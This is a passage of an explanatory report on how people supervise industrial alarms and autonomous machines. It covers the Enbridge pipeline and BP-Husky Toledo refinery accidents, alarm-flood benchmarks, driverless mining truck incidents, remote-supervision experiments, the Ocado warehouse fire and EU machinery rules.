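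The evidence for that conclusion comes from the years before the rupture as well as the night itself. An inspection in 2005 detected the defect that later burst, but Enbridge did not repair it. Between January 2007 and July 2010 the number of controllers grew from 89 to 117, and the effect on safety was not objectively assessed. Enbridge trained controllers mainly as individuals and never trained controllers, analysts and shift leads together. Controllers practised responding to leaks on a simulator each year, but the simulator did not reproduce the leak software's alarms. The company's safety programme covered accidents to workers on site but not the control room, where managers blamed employees for errors.

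Other companies had similar trouble. In a 2005 study of 13 pipeline accidents, the NTSB found that controllers had been slow to recognise the leak in 10. Six weeks after Marshall, a gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California, killing eight people, and investigators again found a control room without clear leadership. Because the failure recurred at different companies, a few careless individuals are unlikely to be the only cause.

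People tend to blame whoever last had a chance to act. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how investigators once blamed pilots for misreading instruments, because the pilot was the person closest to the crash who could have acted differently. Fitts and a colleague then found that the design of the displays and controls made such errors fairly common, especially when pilots were busy.

Hindsight is a second reason for caution, because anyone who knows that the pipe burst can pick out the readings that pointed to it. *Behind Human Error* warns against using that knowledge to decide what people should have noticed, and points out that good diagnosis often requires discounting false alarms.

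The controllers' decisions were still wrong by Enbridge's own rules, and this judgment does not rely on hindsight because the company set the 10-minute limit 19 years before the accident. Three people also raised the possibility of a leak or questioned the missing oil before the phone call. But Enbridge had no procedure that made such a doubt enough to keep the line shut, so replacing the controllers with more careful people would have left the next shift in the same position.

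### What changed

The NTSB's recommendations on the control room went to three organisations:

- It asked Enbridge to train control room staff as teams twice a year, and to make leak detection dependable during shutdowns, start-ups and column separation.
- It asked PHMSA to require team training across the industry, and to extend the tests that controllers must pass to everyone involved in operating decisions.
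- It asked the American Petroleum Institute to develop a standard for safety management systems on pipelines.

Airlines already trained crews to question one another and share information, and the NTSB wanted similar training for pipelines.

By July 2012, Enbridge had required staff to document what they passed on at handovers, added technical specialists to support controllers, and doubled emergency simulator sessions to two a year. It had also prohibited controllers and supervisors from overriding approved procedures, given on-call managers set questions to ask, and moved responsibility for the control room from customer service to operations. The company temporarily reassigned three controllers and two shift leads, and both controllers from the first shift later retired.

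Enbridge also told analysts to state only whether an alarm was valid, which stops them from supplying a cause and a remedy, as the night analyst did. But a supervisor could still take "not valid" to mean "no leak", when the analyst can say only that the software cannot tell. Enbridge re-emphasised the 10-minute limit, but that limit already existed in 2010. The ban on overriding procedures and the larger group of managers on call are more likely to matter, because they make it harder for one shift to persuade itself to exceed the limit.

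## What happens when alerts arrive faster than people can read them?

The Enbridge staff in Edmonton had hours to discuss a few alarms, but operators in an alarm flood have seconds for each one. Engineers usually define a flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. On 20 September 2022, one console at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, received 3,712 alarms between 06:50 and 18:49, about five a minute. At 18:46 a cloud of vapour from naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, caught fire and killed two workers, brothers Ben and Max Morrissey.

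### How one fault sets off many alarms

Suppose a pump supplying cooling water to six machines stops. Flow and pressure in the water main fall below their limits, which sets off two alarms. Each machine's temperature then passes a "high" limit and later a "high-high" limit, which sets off 12 more. If one temperature hovers around its limit and crosses it every 20 seconds, it sets off another 30 alarms in ten minutes. The operator receives 44 alarms from one stopped pump, and only the first two point directly to it.

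Repeated alarms made up much of the alarm flood at the Toledo refinery, according to the CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). Between 17:30 and 18:45, the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six of those sources produced 47% of them.

Operators miss important alarms in a flood partly because newer alarms push them off the screen. At Toledo's peak of 281 alarms in ten minutes, a 30-line list would turn over completely in about a minute if each alarm took a new line. Operators can also misinterpret the alarms they do see. Someone who knows that a pump has stopped expects a stream of resulting alarms, and can easily mistake an alarm from a second, unrelated fault for one of them.

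Alarm floods were a known danger long before 2022. HPOG, a group that advises the oil and gas industry on human performance, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998. Operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. One incident produced 8,500 alarms, or about 12 a minute.

### The day of the fire

The trouble at Toledo began the evening before, when water collected in a drum and spilled into the naphtha stream. By shortly after 07:00 the resulting pressure had opened two relief valves, and the vibration from one of them broke a small drain pipe. Naphtha leaked out but did not catch fire. Staff shut down the unit that normally processed the naphtha and bypassed the gas plant next to it, but they kept the crude oil tower running. During the day shift, the pressure in that tower exceeded its lowest relief valve setting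 11 times.

The console normally had one board operator, who covered the crude tower, the gas plant and several other units, but two worked the night shift that evening. One had recently qualified and had run the console alone for less than a month. The other had six years' experience and had come in to help. Between their arrival and the fire, they received 24 to 281 alarms every ten minutes.

At 16:56 the night shift began cutting the light crude oil from the tower's feed, and the flow stopped within 15 minutes. The tower became unstable, and the drum that collected its naphtha began to overfill. At 17:41 one board operator told the other to open a valve and send the excess to the gas plant, intending to store it in a vessel beyond. But the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower, so the naphtha filled that tower. It then ran out through the bypass line and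 reached the fuel gas drum, which normally held only gas for the refinery's furnaces.

The alarms that could have revealed this fared badly:

- **Tower level.** Two high-level alarms sounded at 17:53. At 18:06 a board operator shelved both, which removed them from the active alarm list for a set period. Naphtha reached the fuel gas drum three minutes later.
- **Drum level.** A high-level alarm sounded at 18:10 and a more severe one at 18:15. A board operator radioed colleagues outside to check the drum at about 18:16.
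- **Flow into the drum.** The alarm for high flow from the gas plant to the drum was the most frequent on the console and sounded 22 times in one minute at 18:30. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.
- **Flammable gas.** A detector near the drum passed its alarm limit at 18:30, but a configuration error had disabled the alarm in the control room. The horn sounded outside, and the reading was still available on the console.

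The CSB attributes the six-minute delay over the drum to the flood of alarms, because about 55 arrived while the operators were dealing with the drum. One operator recalled that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in".

A board operator told the crew outside to drain the drum as fast as they could. The closed drains were too small, so the two brothers opened more valves and released naphtha onto the ground without anyone in the control room knowing. One of these valves was on a level instrument, and the instrument's reading immediately fell to zero. A board operator thought this meant the drum might be emptying. The valve feeding the overflow stayed open until 19:04, 18 minutes after the fire started.

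### How much of the accident did the flood cause?

The CSB concludes that the alarm flood contributed to the incident by overwhelming and distracting the board operators. With fewer alarms, they might have recognised where the liquid was coming from and closed the valve. But they also lacked other information that could have helped. They had no display comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out, although the CSB had recommended one to BP's Texas City refinery after the 2005 explosion. The board operator's shift log for the day was missing. In 2019 naphtha had overflowed into the same drum by the same route, but the refinery's investigation dealt only with a blocked pipe elsewhere, and the company did not effectively tell board operators about the overflow.

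Reducing the number of alarms would also not have restored the shelved alarms or the disabled gas alarm. An automatic shutoff would have been more dependable, because it works the same way however many alarms are sounding. The project team had considered one that would have closed the naphtha valve when the tower's level rose too high, but deleted it in 2016 while designing the gas plant.

### How many alarms are too many?

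The most widely used benchmarks come from EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard by the International Society of Automation, which use similar values. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the guide dates from 1999 and that its fourth edition appeared in December 2024.

| Situation | Benchmark | Toledo console in 2022 |
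|---|---|---|
| Normal running | EEMUA: under 1 alarm in 10 minutes is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too many | 0.8 in January |
| After an upset | EEMUA: under 10 in 10 minutes is manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, over 100 is "definitely excessive" | About 52 on average from 06:50 to 18:49, with a peak of 281 |
| Time spent in flood | ISA: under about 1%, measured over at least 30 days | 0.18% in January, 69% on 20 September |

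The first two benchmarks are for a single operator. Even if the two people on the night shift had split the alarms evenly, each would have faced about 140 in ten minutes at the peak.

The Toledo console had few alarms on an ordinary day. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a study of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes of normal operation, nearly three times Toledo's January rate. On the day before the fire, only one of the Toledo console's 144 ten-minute periods had more than 10 alarms.

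Monthly averages can hide a dangerous day. The ISA target of 1% of time in flood allows about seven hours a month, so a plant can meet it even if one operator spends most of a shift in flood. If 20 September had fallen in a month otherwise like January, the plant would have averaged about 13 alarms an hour that month and been in flood 2.4% of the time. August was worse on both measures, yet it counted as "improving" on BP's own scale of "target", "improving" and "challenging".

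The CSB therefore asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods, including their length and peak rate. ISA intended to do so, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). The refinery's new owner now measures floods daily as well as monthly and reviews every period when a console exceeds a set number of alarms. The CSB accepted these changes in December 2024.

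### What the benchmarks rest on

EEMUA drew heavily on a survey of chemical and power plants done for HSE, and *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) reports the results. A survey can show what alarm rates operators face and find difficult, but not the rate at which they start to fail.

Two experiments at Louisiana State University tested this on a pipeline simulator. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), 39 student volunteers handled between 1 and 20 alarms in ten minutes. They responded equally fast at every rate up to 10, and significantly more slowly at 20. They did better when the screen grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them by time.

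Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in hour-long sessions, at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took significantly longer to respond at 30 alarms per ten minutes than at 25. On average, they took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue began to form. If each alarm takes 26 seconds of attention, the 30 alarms that arrive in ten minutes take 13 minutes to handle.

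Two people involved in this research inferred in Chemical Processing that the EEMUA and ISA figures are conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more. That is a fair reading for people who only have to handle alarms, as the participants did, but the Toledo operators were also trying to steady a crude tower by hand. Even at 19 seconds each, the 55 alarms around the time of the drum alarm needed more than 17 minutes of attention, and two people had about 16 minutes between them. Ten alarms in ten minutes is a sensible planning limit, but nothing in the experiments suggests that performance drops sharply just above it.

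### Suppressing, grouping and ranking

The simplest remedy is to stop one measurement from triggering the same alarm repeatedly. Engineers do this by building deadbands and short delays into alarm thresholds, and the CSB concluded that fuller use of them would have made the Toledo alarm flood more manageable. Unlike a deadband, a delay also postpones the first alarm by a few seconds, which matters little for a slowly filling tank.

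Alarm suppression hides alarms that follow from a known event, such as the low-flow alarm on a pump that an operator has just stopped. When the rules change with the state of the plant, engineers call this state-based alarming. However, a real fault can look like the expected consequence of such an event. At Marshall, the pipeline ruptured three minutes into a planned shutdown, so a rule that hid low-pressure alarms during shutdowns would have hidden the rupture. A safer rule would replace the alarm with a test of what should happen next. The pressure at Marshall should have held after the shutdown, so an alarm when it didn't would have been useful.

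The same reasoning applies to the tower at Toledo. With the gas plant bypassed, the tower was supposed to contain vapour. A low-level alarm was therefore meaningless, but a high-level alarm was more significant than usual because liquid could not drain from the bottom.

Shelving lets operators choose to temporarily hide an alarm they already know about. This removes a distraction, but also the reminder that the problem remains. ISA-18.2 allows companies to forbid shelving for some high-priority or safety alarms. The Toledo system allowed operators to shelve the tower's level alarms.

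Grouping replaces several related alarms with one message. Engineers can search past records for alarms that regularly occur together. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites such research, in which two main alarms would have been enough during a three-day alarm flood. But past records cannot include a combination that has never occurred, and a single message can hide disagreement between instruments. At Toledo, one of the drum's two level instruments indicated a dangerously high level while the other, which technicians had calibrated for a water-based liquid, stuck at about 67%. A combined "drum level high" message would have hidden this difference.

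Ranking leaves every alarm on the screen but marks the most urgent by colour, sound or position. EEMUA and ISA suggest giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. Buddaraju's operators kept up with high and medium alarms by spending less time on low ones, so ranking protected the important alarms. At Toledo, the drum alarm had high priority and its own colour, but the operators still took about six minutes to act on it. A fixed rank also reflects an alarm's usual importance, which may differ from its importance in a particular incident. The best clue to the Toledo overflow was a flow alarm that repeated so often that it probably looked like a nuisance.

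Judging these remedies only by how many alarms they remove can lead companies to cut too many, according to *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, which instead assesses whether each alarm is informative and whether operators can act on it. Toledo's new owner has also begun alarm rationalisation, a review of whether each alarm should exist, what its setting should be, and what response it should prompt.

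### Fewer alarms or fewer tasks?

In *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations*, Simonson, Keebler and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of helping operators through an upset. Eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant, with a few months to 30 years of experience, worked on a realistic simulator. In every scenario, a refrigeration compressor failed and the operator had to isolate the plant. Meanwhile, one valve stuck open but showed as closed on the screen, and the operator had to find it.

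Some scenarios had about 250 alarms, and others had state-based alarms that cut the number to about five. A third alarm scheme used ordinary rationalisation. The researchers also varied whether software, which the plant calls "safe park", carried out most of the shutdown. With safe park, operators made about eight control moves instead of about 120. There were six scenarios for each operator.

State-based alarms and automation each reduced the workload that operators reported. *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021), the researchers' own account, adds that automation also reduced the amount of gas the plant burned off before the operator identified the faulty valve, but that state-based alarms, which cut the number of alarms from 250 to five, made almost no difference.

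The study may understate the benefit of a quieter screen. The operators knew in advance that a valve would fail, so they were already looking for the failure, whereas the worst effect of an alarm flood is to hide a fault that nobody expects. They had also used safe park at their plant for years, while the five-alarm display was new to them. The study had 11 participants from one site, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

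The CSB concluded that shutting down the crude unit earlier in the day, or circulating its oil without new feed, would probably have let the Toledo staff cope with the alarm flood. The refinery had no guidance on which abnormal conditions should trigger either step. The CSB recommended that the new owner write such guidance, give employees clear authority to stop unsafe work, especially during alarm floods, and install automatic protection against overfilling.

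Shutting down also produces alarms and manual work. The crude tower's troubles began with the emergency shutdown that morning, and in July, when the refinery restarted after maintenance, the console was in alarm flood 13% of the time. Software like safe park makes stopping less demanding, but engineers have to build and test it before an upset happens.

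## What changes when the machine acts on its own?

A driverless haul truck brakes by itself when something is wrong, and a person then has to find out why it stopped and whether it can safely continue. On the pipelines in California and Michigan, oil kept escaping while staff debated the alarms. A stopped truck does not cause this kind of continuing harm, but it may start again when people nearby do not expect it. Controllers also supervise many trucks at once, so they pay less attention to the others while they deal with one.

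GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous trucks on surface mines in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. The count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may not yet run without drivers. In 2022 the world total was 1,070, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, who cited a forecast that it would pass 1,800 by the end of 2025. Mining Technology reported that China alone had 2,090 by July 2025 and Australia had 1,024. Komatsu, which introduced the first commercial system in 2008, has put its 1,000th driverless truck into service, according to the Canadian Mining Journal.

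### How a truck stops and restarts

A driverless truck uses satellite positioning to follow a programmed route along the mine's roads. Its sensors, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detect nearby objects. The control system also tracks other vehicles, which report their positions over the mine's wireless network, and draws a virtual boundary around each one. If a boundary crosses the truck's lane, the truck brakes. Vehicles with drivers carry a screen that shows each driverless truck's "permission line", the path it is about to take.

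An autonomous truck can detect an obstacle and still fail to stop in time. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision in which a truck travelling at about 40 km/h detected a water cart in its path but could not avoid it. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries. The controller had sent the truck round a turning loop that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground.

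At 40 km/h a truck covers 11 metres a second. If it takes one second to respond and then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it needs about 32 metres to stop. On a wet road with half the grip, it needs about 52 metres.

After the truck stops, its mode determines what it does next. In exception mode the truck holds its brakes, but it resumes its last command as soon as the cause clears. In suspended mode the truck does not restart just because an obstacle has gone, so workers need to see that it is in this mode before they approach. In manual mode a driver controls the truck from the cab. Lights on the truck show which mode it is in.

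People can also change the mode by accident. In one case, a driver who was calibrating a truck apparently switched it to manual without noticing, and 15 seconds later it drove up the earth bank beside the road.

### What the controller can see and override

Controllers assign routes, set speed limits and take over tasks that a truck cannot finish. At one mine, they had to order a truck to tip its load whenever automatic tipping failed. They were supposed to check the signal lights at the tipping point first, but some trucks still tipped on a red light.

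Some decisions depend on conditions that the controller cannot see. Fully Loaded, an Australian transport magazine, reported a collision between two driverless trucks during sudden rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia. BHP confirmed that it had not applied speed restrictions to the fleet because the weather changed so quickly.

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes a remote operator's view in detail. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, one person supervised up to four bulldozers from a trailer. The main screen showed four camera views from the selected dozer, and a side panel showed two smaller views from each of the others. The operator could switch to any dozer and override its mode at any time. After 12 passes without intervention, a dozer stopped until the operator reconnected to it.

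On 27 May 2019, a trainee working with an instructor was supervising three dozers when one stopped pushing. The trainee switched to it and began looking for the fault. Meanwhile, another dozer reversed into an occupied excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways. The dozer kept moving toward its programmed position and hit the excavator several times. It stopped 14 seconds after the first contact, once its control system detected that its tracks were slipping. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

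Neither of the mine's two position systems could locate the excavator, because it lacked the equipment for one and a damaged sensor had disabled its unit for the other. No alert therefore warned the trainee before the collision. The dozer finally stopped on a fault for slipping tracks, which a dozer stuck in soft ground could also produce. The excavator operator tried to call on the radio, but other traffic blocked the channel, and the call got through only after the dozer had stopped.

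The trainee was responding sensibly to a machine that needed help. When one person supervises several machines, a visible fault on one can draw attention away from a more dangerous problem on another that hasn't triggered an alert.

### What 53 incidents involved

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues sorted the 53 Western Australian incident summaries from 2010 to 2021 by how things went wrong. They gave counts for the two largest groups and examples for the rest.

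| What went wrong | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle with a driver entered a truck's path | 18, including 7 collisions | A water cart driver misread a truck's location on a screen and stopped three metres from it |
| A truck lost its grip on a wet road | 10 | A truck slid down a ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side |
| Communications failed | 1 described | A truck reversed into a parked truck after the network returned |
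| Every part worked, but the combination was dangerous | 2 described | A worker drove a stopped truck into the path of another before its position signal was working |

Some of the other summaries had little to do with automation. In one, lightning struck a truck and burst a tyre.

In the largest group of cases, the trucks detected the other vehicles and braked, but the drivers of those vehicles had lost track of the trucks. The drivers' screens did not always help. One driver was looking away from the road at a screen mounted between the front seats when the vehicle's boundary crossed a truck's lane. The truck and the vehicle stopped about four metres apart.

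In another case, the driver of a light vehicle went through an intersection less than 10 metres from a truck that had braked for it, and neither stopped nor reported the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop. Such excessive reliance is most dangerous on a wet road, where the truck may slide.

The summaries help show where danger remains, which is largely where driverless trucks share roads with people. They cannot show how often these trucks have accidents, because they cover only incidents that companies reported to the regulator and omit the number of trucks and the hours they ran.

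### Are driverless trucks safer?

Driverless trucks have a much better safety record in the available comparisons. At Jimblebar, the haul truck incident rate fell by more than 90% over the four years spanning the introduction of driverless trucks, and BHP later indicated that the improvement had continued. Rio Tinto reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at sites where people drive the trucks.

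Both comparisons use the companies' own records, and a mine may improve its roads and traffic rules when it introduces driverless trucks. But other changes are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large. Driverless trucks also reduce the harm from the collisions that still occur, because nobody is in the cab. No one was hurt when two of them collided in the rain at Jimblebar.

### Two trucks that seemed to be disconnected

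Workers who approach a stopped truck lose that protection, as happened on 29 December 2019 at the Western Australian mine where two trucks drove off while operators were boarding them. The trucks were still connected and in exception mode, held by the protective bubble around nearby vehicles that had lost contact, but staff believed that a failed wireless trailer had disconnected both trucks.

Under both explanations, a truck would be stationary soon after a network failure, so seeing a stopped truck gave staff no reason to prefer either one. But a truck that has lost its connection cannot resume until the connection returns, while a truck held back by a bubble can drive off as soon as the bubble disappears.

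*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mines department (DMIRS), explains that staff removed the bubble themselves by having the vehicles in the area deactivated, because they believed none of the driverless trucks there could resume. A wrong diagnosis of the pump leaves a fault uncorrected, but this one led staff to take the step that set the trucks moving.

The mistake also entered the official record. The incident summary that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce states that the two trucks had "lost communication". The full report corrected this in May 2021.

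The workers could have identified the danger from the mode lights, but they did not look at them. DMIRS also lists other contributory causes:

- Staff did not clearly understand how the trucks behaved in each mode.
- The wireless network had little backup.
- Staff could override functions that were critical to safety.
- The trucks could not detect a person about to board.

The regulator suggests that earlier communication problems may have desensitised the operators. This is plausible, and the controllers at Huntington Beach had also experienced lost connections. But the report gives no count of the earlier problems, and poor training could explain the same behaviour. Workers who do not know that a truck in exception mode can restart have no reason to fear it, even if they have seen few network faults.

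DMIRS told mining companies to define the states in which people can approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also asked the companies to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, so that nobody has to board them.

### When the connection comes back

Other trucks have also started moving when a connection returned. Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* describes a communications outage at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. An excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator was going back, the connection returned, and a truck waiting in position reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. The chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate told mine managers to review their start-up procedures after outages.

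In February 2019, an autonomous truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped while reversing because its wireless connection failed. When coverage returned, its lidar detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed still, but then it reversed into the parked truck. The company's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues disagree and think there was some communication error between the truck and the control room.

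When an alarm clears, it is usually good news for a pump operator, but it can be the most dangerous moment for someone standing near a driverless truck, because the truck may start moving again.

### How many trucks can one person supervise?

Chirgwin (2021), in *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, reported on six years of observation in seven control rooms at four mining companies in Australia. She interviewed more than 100 people and spent five months working as a controller. Several controllers who had run both crewed and driverless fleets expected automation to make their work easier, but found it increased their workload. Some worked up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without a break, often because nobody could replace them.

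One reason is that drivers solve small problems themselves, while a driverless truck passes them to the controller. Companies also added tasks, such as writing reports by hand on events that the software had already recorded. Controllers have to answer radio and telephone calls and deal with visitors as well.

Chirgwin acknowledges that her own experience of the job could bias her observations, and she checked them against other controllers' accounts. Her study is good evidence that the work is heavy, but it did not measure how often controllers missed or misread an alert.

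A simple calculation shows why the number of trucks matters. The fan-out model, which the researchers Olsen and Wood developed for robots, compares how long a machine can run unaided with how long it takes a person to help it. Suppose that a truck runs for 115 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the controller's time. The largest number one controller can handle is

(115 + 5) ÷ 5 = 24

The estimate of 24 trucks is close to the average of 25 that one controller reported. But it assumes that each truck needs help just as the controller finishes with the last one. When other researchers allowed for the time that machines spend waiting, the manageable number fell by 36% to 67%, which would reduce 24 trucks to between 8 and 15.

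Mines also produce many problems at once. If a rainstorm or a network failure stops ten trucks together and each needs five minutes of the controller's time, the last truck waits 45 minutes. The controller then has a strong incentive to find one explanation for all ten.

Some companies expect one person to supervise far more. Albert Hu, chief executive of the Chinese company CiDi, said one specialist could remotely supervise about 100 trucks, according to Soha's *Phát hiện 1.700 xe tải không người lái*, a Vietnamese news report based on Reuters. If each call for help still took five minutes, every truck would have to run unaided for more than eight hours between calls. That is possible at a quiet mine with few other vehicles. But Hu's company sells the trucks, and his figure is not evidence of how well one person would respond to an unusual fault.

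### Warnings when several robots need attention

Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, tested whether warnings help a person supervise several robots. They asked 22 people, mostly students, to supervise simulated robots that followed planned paths on a map. They analysed the results of 21, because one chose to watch without intervening.

Every five seconds one robot began to drift off its path. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already selected it and clicked on the path to send it back. Each participant did the task with three robots and with six, both with and without warnings, for two and a half minutes each time. The warning was an orange icon beside the robot's name in a list.

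Warnings helped more when people watched six robots than when they watched three. With six robots, warnings cut the average response time to a drifting robot by about two seconds, and the median number of robots that stopped fell from two to zero. With three robots, people responded about one second faster with warnings, but the number of stops did not differ significantly.

The improvement in the final score was small. Participants earned 10 points for every second that a robot stayed on its path, so the maximum with six robots was 9,000. Warnings added an average of 172 points, or about 2% of that maximum.

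Warnings also left the robots fewer chances to correct themselves. With six robots and no warnings, a median of 18% of the drifting robots returned to their paths unaided. In the other three conditions the median was zero, because people nearly always stepped in first. Bahodi and colleagues found that people focused more on the alerts when the screen showed them. Some alerts needed no action, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

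The test conditions made warnings look more useful than they might be in a mine. The warnings were never false, and every problem had the same two-click solution, whereas a mine controller may need several minutes and a radio call to find out why a truck has stopped. Participants also dealt with 12 problems a minute, far above the rate that counts as an alarm flood in a refinery.

### When an expected alert does not appear

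In a second experiment, removing an alert made people intervene more often. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 participants to act as remote supervisors of driverless cars. Each watched videos from fleets of 3, 5, 7 and 9 cars for 15 minutes per fleet. Occasionally a car stopped, and the participant had to decide whether to ask another operator to take it over.

The screen showed a timer of how long the car had been still and a text message giving a reason, such as "Stopped In Congestion". A coloured border around the video was green while the car was moving, turned amber once it had been still for ten seconds, and turned red if the car could not determine whether it would be able to move again. The participants had learned that amber meant the stop was probably temporary.

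During one car's last stop in each session, the border did not change colour, although the car stayed still for much longer than ten seconds. Half of these stops were meant to prompt an intervention, and half needed none. People intervened more often in both kinds of situation, and both differences were statistically significant. The researchers had expected people to overlook more of the cars that needed help.

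Bogg and Birrell suggest that an unexplained stop creates an urge to act, and that the amber border reassured people that the car had detected its situation. Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (correlation 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while cars were picking up or dropping off passengers, which took about 45 seconds on average. One participant said that a stop began to look like a system malfunction as time passed without further information.

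By the last stop, participants had seen the border turn amber many times, so they may have taken the missing colour change as a fault in itself. Either way, the results may not apply to someone who had never learned to expect the alert.

People intervened when they saw the orange icon because it meant that a robot had gone off course, but they waited when they saw the amber border because it meant that a stop was probably normal. The border also made them less likely to intervene when a car did need help.

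The experiment probably encouraged intervention more than a real control room would. Asking for help carried no penalty, but sending someone to a haul truck takes time and may put that person in danger. The workers in Western Australia went to the trucks because of someone's explanation for a stop. Similarly, the participants began to suspect a malfunction when the car gave no further information.

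Bogg and Birrell suggest that a vehicle should send a message when it is working as expected and no message when it is unsure. Similarly, a healthy sensor sends a signal of at least 4 milliamps, so losing the signal reveals a cut wire. But a busy controller may not notice one missing message out of 25. An explicit request is easier to notice, and in the same study participants intervened 92% of the time when a car asked for help.

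### A warehouse fire that set off no alert

Silence had the opposite effect at Ocado's automated warehouse in Andover, England, on 5 February 2019, because nobody expected a message. The online grocer used robots to collect goods from two storage grids, each about 120 metres long and 80 metres wide. People could not normally enter the grids, so staff were unlikely to come across a fire inside one.

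Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the start of the fire from security cameras:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | An electrical arc started a fire while a robot was charging |
| 02:15 | An engineer saw the fire |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers came on |
| After 02:26 | Staff switched the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again |
| About 02:45 | Staff called the fire service |

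The warehouse had a system that sampled the air for early signs of fire, but it did not detect this one, so staff had no alert to dismiss for the first 34 minutes. In the terms used for pumps and pipelines, this was a missed event, and the lack of an alert made the building seem safe.

After the engineer saw the fire, uncertainty about a sensor was no longer the problem, but staff tried to put the fire out themselves and waited about half an hour before calling for help. They also switched the sprinklers off for five minutes. The fire service found that the fire grew significantly during that time, and it considered the shut-off a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure to work as designed. It does not report why staff switched them off. People at the Western Australian mine had also overridden an automatic protection while trying to deal with the problem there.

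Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked at the site over four days, but the building was a total loss. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's follow-up report, *Presentation* (2019), concludes that nothing the firefighters did could have changed the outcome, given the delay and the sprinkler shut-off. That leaves open whether an immediate call would have saved the building. Either way, there was a good case for leaving the sprinklers on, because the loss from a growing fire was far larger than the cost of water-damaged groceries.

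### What European law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), includes rules on supervising autonomous mobile machinery. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Gowling WLG.

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires such machines to have a supervisory function with these features:

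- **Information:** The supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely. It must show how the machine is operating and moving, and alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that require intervention.
- **Control:** The supervisor may use the function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state.
- **Visibility:** These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working.
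- **Dependence on supervision:** The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The visibility rule addresses the real danger that a supervisor will start a machine without seeing a person beside it. However, it concerns commands from the supervisor, and the trucks in Western Australia restarted without one. The rules also apply to the design of the machine and set no limit on how many machines one person may supervise, so a company could meet them and still give a controller more trucks than they can handle.

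According to Gowling WLG, an independent body will also have to certify safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion article from August 2026, reports that a law agreed in May removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. The article argues that this leaves a gap because the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific requirements in the meantime.

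## Do better detectors, graded alerts and explanations help?

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a machine to alert its supervisor to dangerous situations, but it does not specify how to make the alert easy to judge. Developers propose three improvements: trained detectors that raise fewer false alarms, graded alerts that show how likely they are to be true, and software that explains an alert or suggests a response. In experiments, graded alerts reduced needless actions but did not clearly reduce the number of faults people missed. People dealt with simple faults faster when they had an AI assistant, but the assistant did not clearly improve the outcome of an alarm flood.

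### Why a trained detector can be harder to judge

A threshold applies to one reading, whereas engineers can train a detector on how several readings normally move together. Suppose a pump usually turns at about 3,000 revolutions a minute, with a standard deviation of 100, and its bearing averages 70 °C, with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The bearing runs hotter when the pump turns faster, with a correlation of 0.9. One day the pump turns at 2,850 revolutions a minute and the bearing reads 74.5 °C.

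Each reading is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, and the temperature is well below the 79 °C alarm limit. But the bearing is hotter than usual while the pump is slower than usual, so the two readings are 3 standard deviations apart. Because they normally move together, the typical gap is only

√(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 0.45

The actual gap is nearly seven times as large, so the detector raises an alert. This early warning is useful because a bearing that is short of oil may run hotter than normal for its speed long before it reaches 79 °C.

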